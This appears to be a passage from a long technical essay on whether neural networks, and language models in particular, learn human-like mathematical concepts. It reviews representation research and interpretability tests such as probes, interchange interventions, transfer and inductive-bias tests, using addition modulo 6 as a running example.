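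These experiments rule out the stronger conclusion as a general claim. A network can learn from sequences alone to represent a structure that the sequences never explicitly describe, and its predictions then depend on that representation. Mathematical writing is far messier than the output of a three-state machine, so the experiments don't show that a language model represents $S_3$ or the integers, but a sceptic can't conclude from the training objective alone that it doesn't.

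Premise 1 also no longer fully describes current models, because developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Abram Demski discusses the effect in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who is sceptical that advanced AI is near. In Demski's account, a model that only imitates can at best do what people write about in quantity. Rewarding it according to people's ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, and using a program to check answers raises it further. With such a program, the forum's answer of 10 cents receives no reward, but a mathematician's method is rewarded no more than any other method that reaches the correct answer.

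### Premise 2: text leaves out the thinking

Benson-Tilsen defends this premise in the same exchange. He argues that nearly all mathematicians write little about how they think, and that Pólya, Hadamard and Gromov are the exceptions. Published proofs leave out the failed ideas and the small judgements about what to try next, so a model never trains on them. "The discovery process isn't trained," he writes. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and saying that its real product is human understanding.

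This seems right as a description of published proofs. Its implications for learning are less clear, because students also learn largely from finished proofs and have to rebuild much of the thinking themselves. Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that to explain what it is to understand mathematics, we should describe the abilities that people use when they reason about it. If so, the text needn't contain the understanding, since practice gives people many abilities that nobody has managed to describe. Reinforcement learning gives a model a kind of practice, including failed attempts of its own.

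This practice consists of solving problems that someone else has posed, so it does not directly reward a model for deciding which ideas deserve a definition. Some problems do call for a new concept, however, as Asvin G. (2025) argues in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*. An example is the colouring of squares used to prove that dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed.

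The written record also contains more of mathematicians' concepts than a bare list of results would. *Compression is all you need* proposes that human mathematics, unlike the totality of valid deductions, can be compressed through definitions, lemmas and theorems built on one another. The paper models a deduction as a string of symbols and a definition as a name for part of the string. Suppose the string is 1,000 copies of one symbol. If blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 copies each have a name, six names are enough to write the string, since $1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8$. When the order of different symbols matters, most strings contain too little repetition for a modest number of names to shorten them much. If human mathematics is like the first case, its definitions record what mathematicians found worth reusing, and they are all in the text. A network that learned to use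 them could presumably predict the rest of the text with fewer resources.

Demski cites an experiment as evidence that models can also infer what no text states. Researchers trained language models on only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replies that this only attaches a new label to ideas the model already had, which is not the important part. He contrasts it with a child who first learns to think about chairs and later learns the word. The experiment does show that a model can learn a rule its training text never states explicitly, but it can't settle Benson-Tilsen's objection, because any function a model can write in code is built from parts the model had already encountered.

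### Premise 3: many organisations, one output

The best illustration of this premise comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers can also draw each neuron's activity across all inputs as a picture, which nobody can do for a language model.

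The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next generation by varying the networks behind them, so the skull emerged without anyone aiming for it. For the comparison, the researchers rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then built a second network with the same layers and random connection weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull pixel by pixel, which produced a picture that looks identical to the first.

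The networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, so one set of connections serves both halves of the skull. Some of its neurons correspond to recognisable parts, such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output, not in any of the 12 inner layers. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, many of the changes made sense, such as the mouth opening or one eye winking. Varying a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

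Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because ideas that should be independent interfere with one another. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, which has a single mechanism for each idea and keeps the mechanisms for different ideas separate. The fractured network resembles the patchwork for addition modulo 6, but it gives no wrong answers that would reveal its structure.

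The trained network's disorder remained when the researchers looked at other combinations of neurons and when they moved the weights in random directions, which is evidence against a hidden order. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can produce the same outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. Premise 3 therefore holds, but how often the difference arises in practice depends on premise 4.

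### Premise 4: what gradient descent favours

The skull is also the main evidence for this premise, but the inference is weaker here. People bred the evolved network, and they tend to like symmetry. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th rounds of selection, long before anything looked like a skull, and the later networks inherited it. The argument therefore compares a network that human taste shaped over many generations with one that had to reproduce a single target. An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the target matters more than the algorithm. When they gave an evolutionary algorithm like Picbreeder's the finished images as goals, it produced larger and more bloated networks than the originals.

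A network trained on a single picture also gains little by reusing anything. The trained network was trained on every pixel of the skull, and on no other skull, so it could fit the two sides separately without losing accuracy. A language model's training text includes addition in school exercises, invoices and physics papers, and one mechanism for addition would help it predict all of them. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on enough skulls might cause a network to represent them in a unified way. They suggest the experiment but did not run it.

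Their evidence about language models is mostly behavioural, from small tests of old models. GPT-3 answered 9 in all three trials when asked to count 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but 10 every time when asked to count 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign of separate procedures for adding, but the model might equally have had one procedure and sometimes applied it to the wrong numbers. GPT-4 counts both correctly. In April 2025 GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list on request, but failed in all three trials to do the same with words.

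Their better evidence comes from inside a transformer that researchers had trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned to encode the state of the board from the moves alone. Other researchers then found that it updated this encoding with a large collection of local rules, such as one that applies when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would learn one rule for flipping discs and apply it along any line. So the network tracks the board at least approximately, but it does so with something close to a collection of special cases. Studies of arithmetic in large models have also found collections of narrow rules.

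Kumar and colleagues suspect that gradient descent produces fractured representations because of the order of learning. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, so calculus can build on it. A language model trains on both at once. It gets some credit for predicting a calculation inside a calculus problem before its general arithmetic is any good, so it may develop special rules for such calculations that later training never merges with the general ones. The researchers also predict that fracture should be worst where data are scarce, as at the frontier of research, and that models should handle new material poorly there. That prediction looks weaker now, since by 2026 language models had settled several problems that had been open for decades. But the hypothesis allows a fractured network to perform perfectly, as in the skull example, so good results can't refute it, and testing it requires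 examining the network's internal representations.

Shai's group did so with transformers small enough to analyse exactly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated text from five parallel hidden processes. Each token combined one symbol from each process, but the network received it as an arbitrary number from 0 to 431, with nothing to show that it had parts. To predict well, a network could track every combination of hidden states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. It could also track each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in all.

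The networks learned the separate version. Their activations used about 10 dimensions, with the five processes in independent directions, and wider networks with ample room for 242 dimensions gave similar results. The researchers then linked the processes, so that tracking them separately lost information and made predictions slightly worse. The networks still learned the separate version first, then gradually added dimensions to recover the lost information. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a related result for pairs of interacting agents. Transformers trained on the agents' joint behaviour kept a separate belief state for each agent, and the transformers' predictions depended on both states.

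This is direct evidence against the "entangled" half of the hypothesis, and it comes from transformers trained by gradient descent on next-token prediction, unlike the skull network. It bears less on the "fractured" half, because the experiment shows that networks represent different things separately, but not that they represent the same thing consistently when it appears in different forms. A preference for independent parts also need not produce a mathematician's concepts. For addition modulo 6, it might well favour representing each number by its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3, which can be added separately, over representing it as a rotation of a clock hand.

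### Would all capable learners converge?

Premise 4 would fail in every case if all capable learners ended up with the same abstractions. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a slightly weaker claim, that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds converge on the same abstractions, it is because the minds are similar. For example, an agent might be able to flip the pixels of a 6-by-6 grid between black and white. If it scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and has to keep its program short, it will probably come to use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If it scores points for a white rim and a black centre, it will use "rim" and "centre" instead. An agent with plenty of memory might use no categories and store a rule for each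 of the 36 pixels. Different senses and surroundings also lead to different abstractions. If the hypothesis is limited to minds with the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the paper argues, it becomes nearly trivial.

A defender of the hypothesis answers in the comments that it requires only one of those conditions, a similar environment. Agents with narrow tasks may well use different abstractions, but the hypothesis would be refuted if highly capable, general-purpose agents with different goals failed to converge on the same ones. On this view, other abstractions can work, but the natural ones are much more efficient to use.

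Language models learn from much the same written mathematics as mathematicians do, but they can store far more of it, and their training rewards predictions and correct answers rather than explanations a colleague can follow. The critic should therefore expect their abstractions to differ from ours, and the defender should expect the difference to shrink as the models improve. Both could be partly right about mathematics if capable learners all tracked the same structures but encoded them differently.

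In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea for neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that models, as they grow and improve, converge on one representation space that reflects the statistical structure of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues' evidence was that better models are more alike in which items they place close together.

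Later tests support only a weaker version of the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common measures of similarity give wider and deeper networks higher scores by chance alone. After correcting for this, it found little evidence that models share a global geometry, but items still tended to have the same near neighbours in different models. Two models might both place 7 next to 6 and 8, for instance, but differ in where they place 7 relative to 700. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the identities of near neighbours match across models, but their distances do not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflicting results to the measures, each of which uses a different standard for what counts as the same representation. They also find that the training procedure and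 objective determine which standards independently trained models reliably meet, which gives some support to the sceptics' emphasis on training.

Agreement between representations need not mean agreement in reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems, 200 of them school mathematics. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' activations for the same problems, with the averages subtracted, then

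$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations match after a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The Platonic hypothesis suggests that models should agree most where they represent the world correctly. Across all problems, Usama and Chang found the reverse, with an average score of 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. Mathematics was an exception, with a score of 0.89 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble one another, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. If this explanation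 is right, models are most likely to converge in mathematics.

All these scores are hard to interpret because pairs of untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while pairs of trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the similarity evidently comes from the design of the networks. The study also includes a causal test, with a weak result. A probe trained on one model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%. Removing the information that the probe used changed at most 5.5% of answers, which is unsurprising given how little the probe had found.

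None of these comparisons includes a mathematician. Even if language models agreed completely, they might all have learned the same non-human abstractions from the same text.

### How orderly is human mathematics?

The sceptics' argument assumes that a mathematician's own concepts are unified and systematic, which Lampinen (2026) doubts in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. He argues that people learn to manipulate symbols by exact rules with effort, mostly using marks on paper, and that what they carry in their heads afterwards is an approximation. When he and a colleague taught people some basic facts about cyclic groups through worked examples, the learners did little better than chance on formal questions about such groups in general, and almost none could consistently draw correct formal inferences. Professional mathematicians also publish errors, and the Jacobian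 conjecture attracted many false proofs before a language model found a counterexample.

Lampinen's account of the International Mathematical Olympiad is consistent with this view. In 2024, a DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard by working in the formal language Lean, after people had translated the problems for it. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. He concludes that intuition and pattern recognition drive mathematical reasoning in both people and models, and that formal symbols are an external tool.

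The reply refutes one argument for the weaker conclusion, namely that models are unlike us because they use approximate rules. But it does not show that models and people use similar approximations. The people in the group-theory experiment were beginners, and a mathematician who makes a mistake about groups may still have a single idea of a group. Lampinen himself notes that mathematicians differ greatly in how they reason.

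In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen instead argues that a model's concepts differ from ours because they do not grow. He grants that they resemble ours in some respects, since the model can combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them. But he thinks they are "fixed, partial concepts" that the model will not rework to fit a new context as a person would. Reports from 2026 leave this open. *The Slogan Strikes Again* describes Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, inventing a compact language of its own for a particular problem, while *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* finds no conceptually new theories from AI so far.

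Benson-Tilsen also describes what he calls a broken inference. When a person speaks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra, we can infer that they have a feel for the objects involved. They will recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, and they can sense which facts still hold when a property is added or removed. He thinks the same sentences from a language model don't support this inference, because training selects for performance that is quick to produce, easy to score and common in the data. Someone who understands groups, for example, can drop the requirement that every element has an inverse and see that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on now qualify under addition. They can also see that cancellation, which holds in every group, still works for these numbers but is no longer guaranteed in general. A model may be able to do the same, but its fluency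 about groups doesn't show that it can.

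## Tests that would tell the possibilities apart

Neither a high score on a set of problems nor fluent talk about groups is strong evidence for any one of the four possibilities. The patchwork for addition modulo 6 fails on only three of the 36 sums, so an examiner who picks ten different sums at random has a 36% chance of missing all three. Errors are more informative than correct answers. A model that fails on exactly those three sums is probably using rules that don't cover them. But a model that tracks the group can also make mistakes, for example by misreading an unusual prompt, so a low score isn't conclusive either.

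Better tests examine the model's internals or how it learns something new. Addition modulo 6 is small enough that we can work out what each possibility predicts. As before, our example of a human-like organisation is a six-hour clock, and our example of a different organisation that also captures the group's structure is pairs of remainders.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe trained to separate the even numbers from the odd ones among 0 to 5 will almost certainly succeed, however the model represents them. In five or more dimensions, a flat boundary can split six unrelated vectors in any of the 64 possible ways, and a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. The probe would therefore succeed even on a lookup table that assigned each number an arbitrary vector.

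In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this problem. A researcher gives each number a random label, say red for 0, 1 and 4 and blue for 2, 3 and 5, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. Nothing in the model corresponds to red and blue, so any success comes from the probe memorising the labels. Only the probe's extra accuracy on evenness, compared with the random labels, counts as evidence about the model, and here there is none. With a larger group, such as the integers modulo 100, the researcher can also train the probe on 80 of the numbers and test it on the other 20.

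With these precautions, probes for the two remainders should work on the remainder system but may fail on a clock. Suppose the clock's activations place each number $n$ at an angle of $60n$ degrees on a circle. The even numbers then form one triangle and the odd numbers another, and the triangles overlap to make a six-pointed star, so no straight line separates even from odd. A probe for position on the circle would still succeed. In a patchwork, a probe should find whatever decides which rule applies, such as whether the sum contains a 5. In a system that only associates strings, a probe for evenness should do no better than one for random labels, unless even numbers are used differently in the training text.

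A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and it may be detecting a different quantity from the one it was trained to predict. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the last digit of the answer depends only on $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by detecting the 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They looked for 108 quantities involved in adding or multiplying two-digit numbers, at five layers of each model. In 89% of the 1,620 combinations of quantity, layer and model, the activations varied with the quantity more than chance would explain.

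They then applied stricter tests of whether the activations formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity being studied or to a related one, and whether disrupting it changed the model's output. Of the 1,330 cases in which they could judge which quantity the shape belonged to, only 46 passed every test. They consider this count conservative, since each case had to clear several thresholds, and they examined only the activations at the final equals sign. Disrupting a shape affected the output about as often when it belonged to a related quantity (42% of cases) as when it belonged to the quantity being studied (41%). So an intervention can show that a pattern affects the answer even when the researcher is wrong about what the pattern represents.

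### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what a pattern of activations represents and how the network uses it. The hypothesis is an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "find the answer's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3, then combine them". The researcher runs the network on two problems, called the base and the source. She then reruns the base, replacing the activations that supposedly hold one intermediate result with those from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the network's new answer should match the one the algorithm gives when the same intermediate result is swapped.

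Let the base be $1 + 2$ and the source $2 + 2$. The base's answer, 3, is the pair $(1, 0)$, and the source's answer, 4, is $(0, 1)$. Swapping the source's even parity into the base gives $(0, 0)$, so the network should answer 0. That would be striking, because neither problem has 0 as its answer. Copying the whole state from the source would produce 4 in almost any network, including a lookup table, so that result would not be evidence about parity.

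Write $N(b, s)$ for the network's answer to base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $A(b, s)$ for the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy over $n$ pairs of problems is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)],$$

the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts. A score below 1 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the answers to the base and the source are independent and equally likely to be any of the six numbers, they have the same parity half the time, and the algorithm then predicts no change. A swap that has no effect at all therefore scores 0.5. It is more informative to count only pairs whose parities differ, on which such a swap scores 0.

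If the model uses the remainder system, swapping parities should score close to 1. On the clock, parity has no direction of its own, and moving a number along a straight line usually leaves it between two hours. Turning the state by a sixth of a circle, however, should raise every answer by one. In a patchwork, a swap should work only for sums that the relevant rule covers, so the researcher should report scores separately for different kinds of sums. In a lookup table with arbitrary states, only replacing the whole state should have a predictable effect.

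Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, used such swaps to study how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. When they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, a successful swap made the model answer 3. The copied activations therefore carried the information that the first number was larger, not the answer 60. The model's activations for numbers lie along a curve, but swapping along a single straight direction was enough to change many of its answers. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on the curve to compare numbers. Hindupur and colleagues limit the claim to comparison, since the model may use the curve for other tasks.

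Interventions can mislead too. A swap can create a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces, and so activate a pathway that normally does nothing. Comparing the swap with a random change of the same size doesn't rule this out.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A network seldom stores parity in a single neuron, so the researcher needs a map $\phi$ from activations to coordinates, with a separate coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables. She applies $\phi$, swaps one coordinate and maps back with $\phi^{-1}$. Researchers usually find $\phi$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects. The procedure is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for interpretability research. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if some map makes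 interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network.

But a sufficiently flexible map can be enough on its own to make the prediction come true. Suppose a lookup table stores an arbitrary vector for each answer, and $\phi$ sends the vector for 0 to $(0, 0)$, the vector for 3 to $(1, 0)$, and so on. To swap in an even parity when the answer is 3, we apply $\phi$ to get $(1, 0)$, change this to $(0, 0)$, and apply $\phi^{-1}$. The result is the vector for 0, so the table outputs 0. The accuracy is perfect although the table never uses parity, because all the information about remainders is in $\phi$. The same method works on the clock.

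Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The set of possible inputs must be finite or countable. Each layer must preserve all the information in the input and, for each possible output, have some state that produces it. The network must also be large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order. They argue that real language models roughly meet these conditions.

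Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps, even for networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With flexible maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the alignment score rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task.

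The dilemma is that linear maps may miss what a network encodes in a more complicated way, while unrestricted maps find anything. Sutter and colleagues discuss several restrictions:

- Allow only linear maps. This makes sense if there is independent reason to think that the model encodes the variables linearly.
- Report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. A simple map that works is better evidence than a complicated one, but nobody has a principled rule for weighing complexity against accuracy.
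- Require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When they fitted a map to some names and tested it on others, it did badly.

The last restriction seems the most promising for mathematics. A map that has found a real encoding of parity should work for numbers it wasn't fitted on, whereas a map fitted to a lookup table has no basis for identifying their vectors. This test needs a group with more than six elements. The experiments with random weights suggest also fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, the success is due to the map rather than to anything the network learned.

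### Transfer to an isomorphic structure

A person who knows that addition modulo 6 and multiplication modulo 7 are the same group can use one to learn the other. To test whether a model can do this, a researcher trains or prompts it on the sums, gives it a few of the products in invented symbols, and counts how many products it needs to complete the table. In principle, very few are enough. Once the model knows that the symbol for 3 corresponds to 1 in the sums, the product $3 \times 3 = 2$ shows which symbol corresponds to 2, and it can work out the rest in the same way. Repeated multiplication by 5 also produces the whole group, so a fair scorer would accept a translation that starts from either 3 or 5.

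Practice with sums may also make a model better at filling in tables of any kind, so the researcher needs a comparison with a structure that is not isomorphic to the sums, such as the symmetric group $S_3$, which also has six elements. $S_3$ may be harder just because it isn't commutative, so she should also try a commutative table that isn't associative. Only a larger improvement on a table isomorphic to the sums than on these comparison tables suggests that the model transferred the structure.

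The clock and the remainder system should both show this advantage if they are notation-independent. A model that tracks the group may still show no advantage if it keeps separate procedures for the two notations, so a failure to transfer does not rule out tracking. A patchwork might transfer single rules. For example, it might reuse the rule that adding 5 is a step backwards, because multiplying by 5 is also a step backwards among the products. A lookup table should show no advantage, because its stored sums would not help with the products.

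Results from relabelled problems are hard to interpret. A large model was probably trained on text about multiplication modulo 7, so it may succeed by recognising it behind the invented symbols. It may also fail because strange symbols can make a problem harder to read, even when the mathematics is no harder.

### Inductive bias: extending a little new data

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. This bias can distinguish two systems that both track a group. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) on a new label, using examples in which 0 and 2 are labeled "yes" and 3 and 5 are labeled "no". She then tests the model on 1 and 4.

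On the clock, 1 lies between 0 and 2, and 4 lies between 3 and 5, so the natural extension is "yes" for 1 and "no" for 4. In the remainder system, the simplest rule that fits the examples is that even numbers get "yes", so 1 should get "no" and 4 should get "yes". A patchwork should follow whichever of its rules fits the examples. A lookup table provides no basis for either answer.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a general test and applied it to planetary motion. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

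$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits acquires only something like Kepler's knowledge or also something like Newton's.

In one study, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted new solar systems very accurately, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the motion in Newtonian mechanics. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and checked how it extended the function. The copies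 often gave similar values to orbits in very different states and different values to orbits in very similar states.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. A program then searched for a formula in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ that fitted the predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. To check the method, they gave a simple predictor the true masses and positions. The program recovered Newton's law from that predictor's predictions all five times.

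Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network applies different makeshift laws to different data, which would make it a patchwork. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that it hadn't learned Newton's law. All five formulas describe one fine-tuned network, and a program that must fit a short formula to inaccurate predictions may well find a different formula in each sample. Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 positions and ten example forces from each of five solar systems. Most of the models' predictions were poor, but the experiment was small and newer models have replaced those three.

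They ran a version of the test on discrete structures, which are closer to finite groups. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after a sequence $x$, and let $m_D(x)$ be the label that the network gives $x$ after fine-tuning on a small dataset $D$. In each dataset, every state gets a random label of 0 or 1. The test measures two probabilities over many datasets and pairs of sequences:

$$P[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')] \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - P[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')].$$

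The first score is high if the network treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and the second is high if it tells different states apart. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

One of the structures was a line of five positions, on which a walker steps left, steps right or stays put. A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal next step, but scored only 0.48 and 0.68 on the two measures. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks had particular trouble telling apart states that allow the same next moves, such as the three inner positions on the line, where a walker can step either way. This fits the sceptics' view that training on prediction favours distinctions that matter for the next token, though the transformer still separated the inner positions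 to some extent.

A network can score low on this test and still have learned something about the state. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the test's two measures, and an untrained one did at least as well. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained one reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. The scores also depend on the amount of new data. With 500 examples instead of 10, the pretrained transformer's first score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its second rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

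### A reply on planetary motion

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to find Newton's law to how the experiment presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to the trained network, it recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit showed up as four blurred clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, so a network that can't measure distance is unlikely to learn it.

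Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simplified problem, with one planet per sequence and coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. What probes recovered depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian one predicted orbits more accurately.

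The reply makes it likely that the first experiment says as much about its tokens as about transformers. It also suggests that a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it tracks a different and equally real structure. But the evidence comes from probes, which can't show that the network uses the force. In the two-position case there is also a simpler explanation for the probes' success. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

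$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{a}_i\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The force is therefore close to a weighted sum of the two positions that the network receives and the one that it predicts. A linear probe might recover it from any accurate network with those inputs. To answer Vafa and colleagues fully, someone would have to fine-tune the new networks on a few forces and see whether they extend them by Newton's law.

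### When a test finds nothing

A negative result can easily mislead. A linear probe finds no parity in the clock, although a number's position on the circle determines whether it is even. A probe may also fail because the researcher described the concept in the wrong terms. Probes for the Othello board, for instance, gave different results when researchers labelled the pieces by colour than when they labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's.

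Some tests require more than the concept they are meant to detect. Kvinge and colleagues looked for signs that small networks treat a group's identity element $e$ as special. In one test, they left an element $g$ out of training and asked the networks for $g \star e$. No network answered reliably, and Kvinge and colleagues say it is unclear whether the networks lack the concept or the methods missed it. Each element enters these networks as an arbitrary symbol, so a network not trained on $g$ has had no chance to learn what it represents. A person asked the same question would at least know that $g$ belongs to the group.

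Interventions can miss a concept as well. If a model computes parity in two places, disrupting one may not change the model's answer, because the other still computes parity.

The best protection is to first try the method on a system that certainly has the concept, as Vafa and colleagues did with their simple predictor. For groups, a researcher could build a network by hand that adds pairs of remainders, and check that the probe and swaps find the parity. If they do, failing to find it in a trained network is much better evidence that the parity isn't there, at least not in that form.

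### Predictions for addition modulo 6

| Test | Tracks and human-like (clock) | Tracks but organised differently (remainders) | Patchwork | Association without tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary problems | High | High | High, with errors on sums that no rule covers | High on familiar strings, and perfect for a complete lookup table |
| Linear probe, with control tasks and unseen numbers | Finds the position on a circle but not parity | Finds both remainders | Finds what decides which rule applies | No better than on random labels, unless the text treats the numbers differently |
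| Interchange intervention with a restricted map | Swapping parity fails, but turning the state by a sixth of a circle adds 1 | Swapping in an even parity turns 3 into 0 | Swaps work only for some kinds of sums | Only replacing the whole state has a predictable effect |
| Transfer to products modulo 7 | Fast, if notation-independent | Fast, if notation-independent | Only single rules carry over | No faster than for an unrelated table |
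| Inductive bias, after "yes" for 0 and 2 and "no" for 3 and 5 | "Yes" for 1, "no" for 4 | "No" for 1, "yes" for 4 | Depends on which rule fits the examples | No consistent pattern |

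## What small networks learn when trained on a group

The most complete accounts of how a network does mathematics come from networks with one to a few layers that were never trained on text. Each network takes two elements of a single finite group and learns to output the result of combining them. Researchers can list every possible input with its correct answer and inspect every parameter, so they can check a proposed mechanism much more thoroughly than in a language model.

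In a typical experiment, researchers train the network on part of the group's table and test it on the rest. They encode each element as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the element. The input therefore doesn't show that 6 follows 5, or that the lists stand for numbers.

### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

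When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found the rotation method mentioned earlier, which works as follows. Let $P$ be the modulus, choose a whole number $k$ as the frequency, and set $w = 2\pi k / P$. The network first gives each number $n$ the coordinates $(\cos wn, \sin wn)$, which are a position on a circle. It then multiplies the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ and combines the products:

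$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

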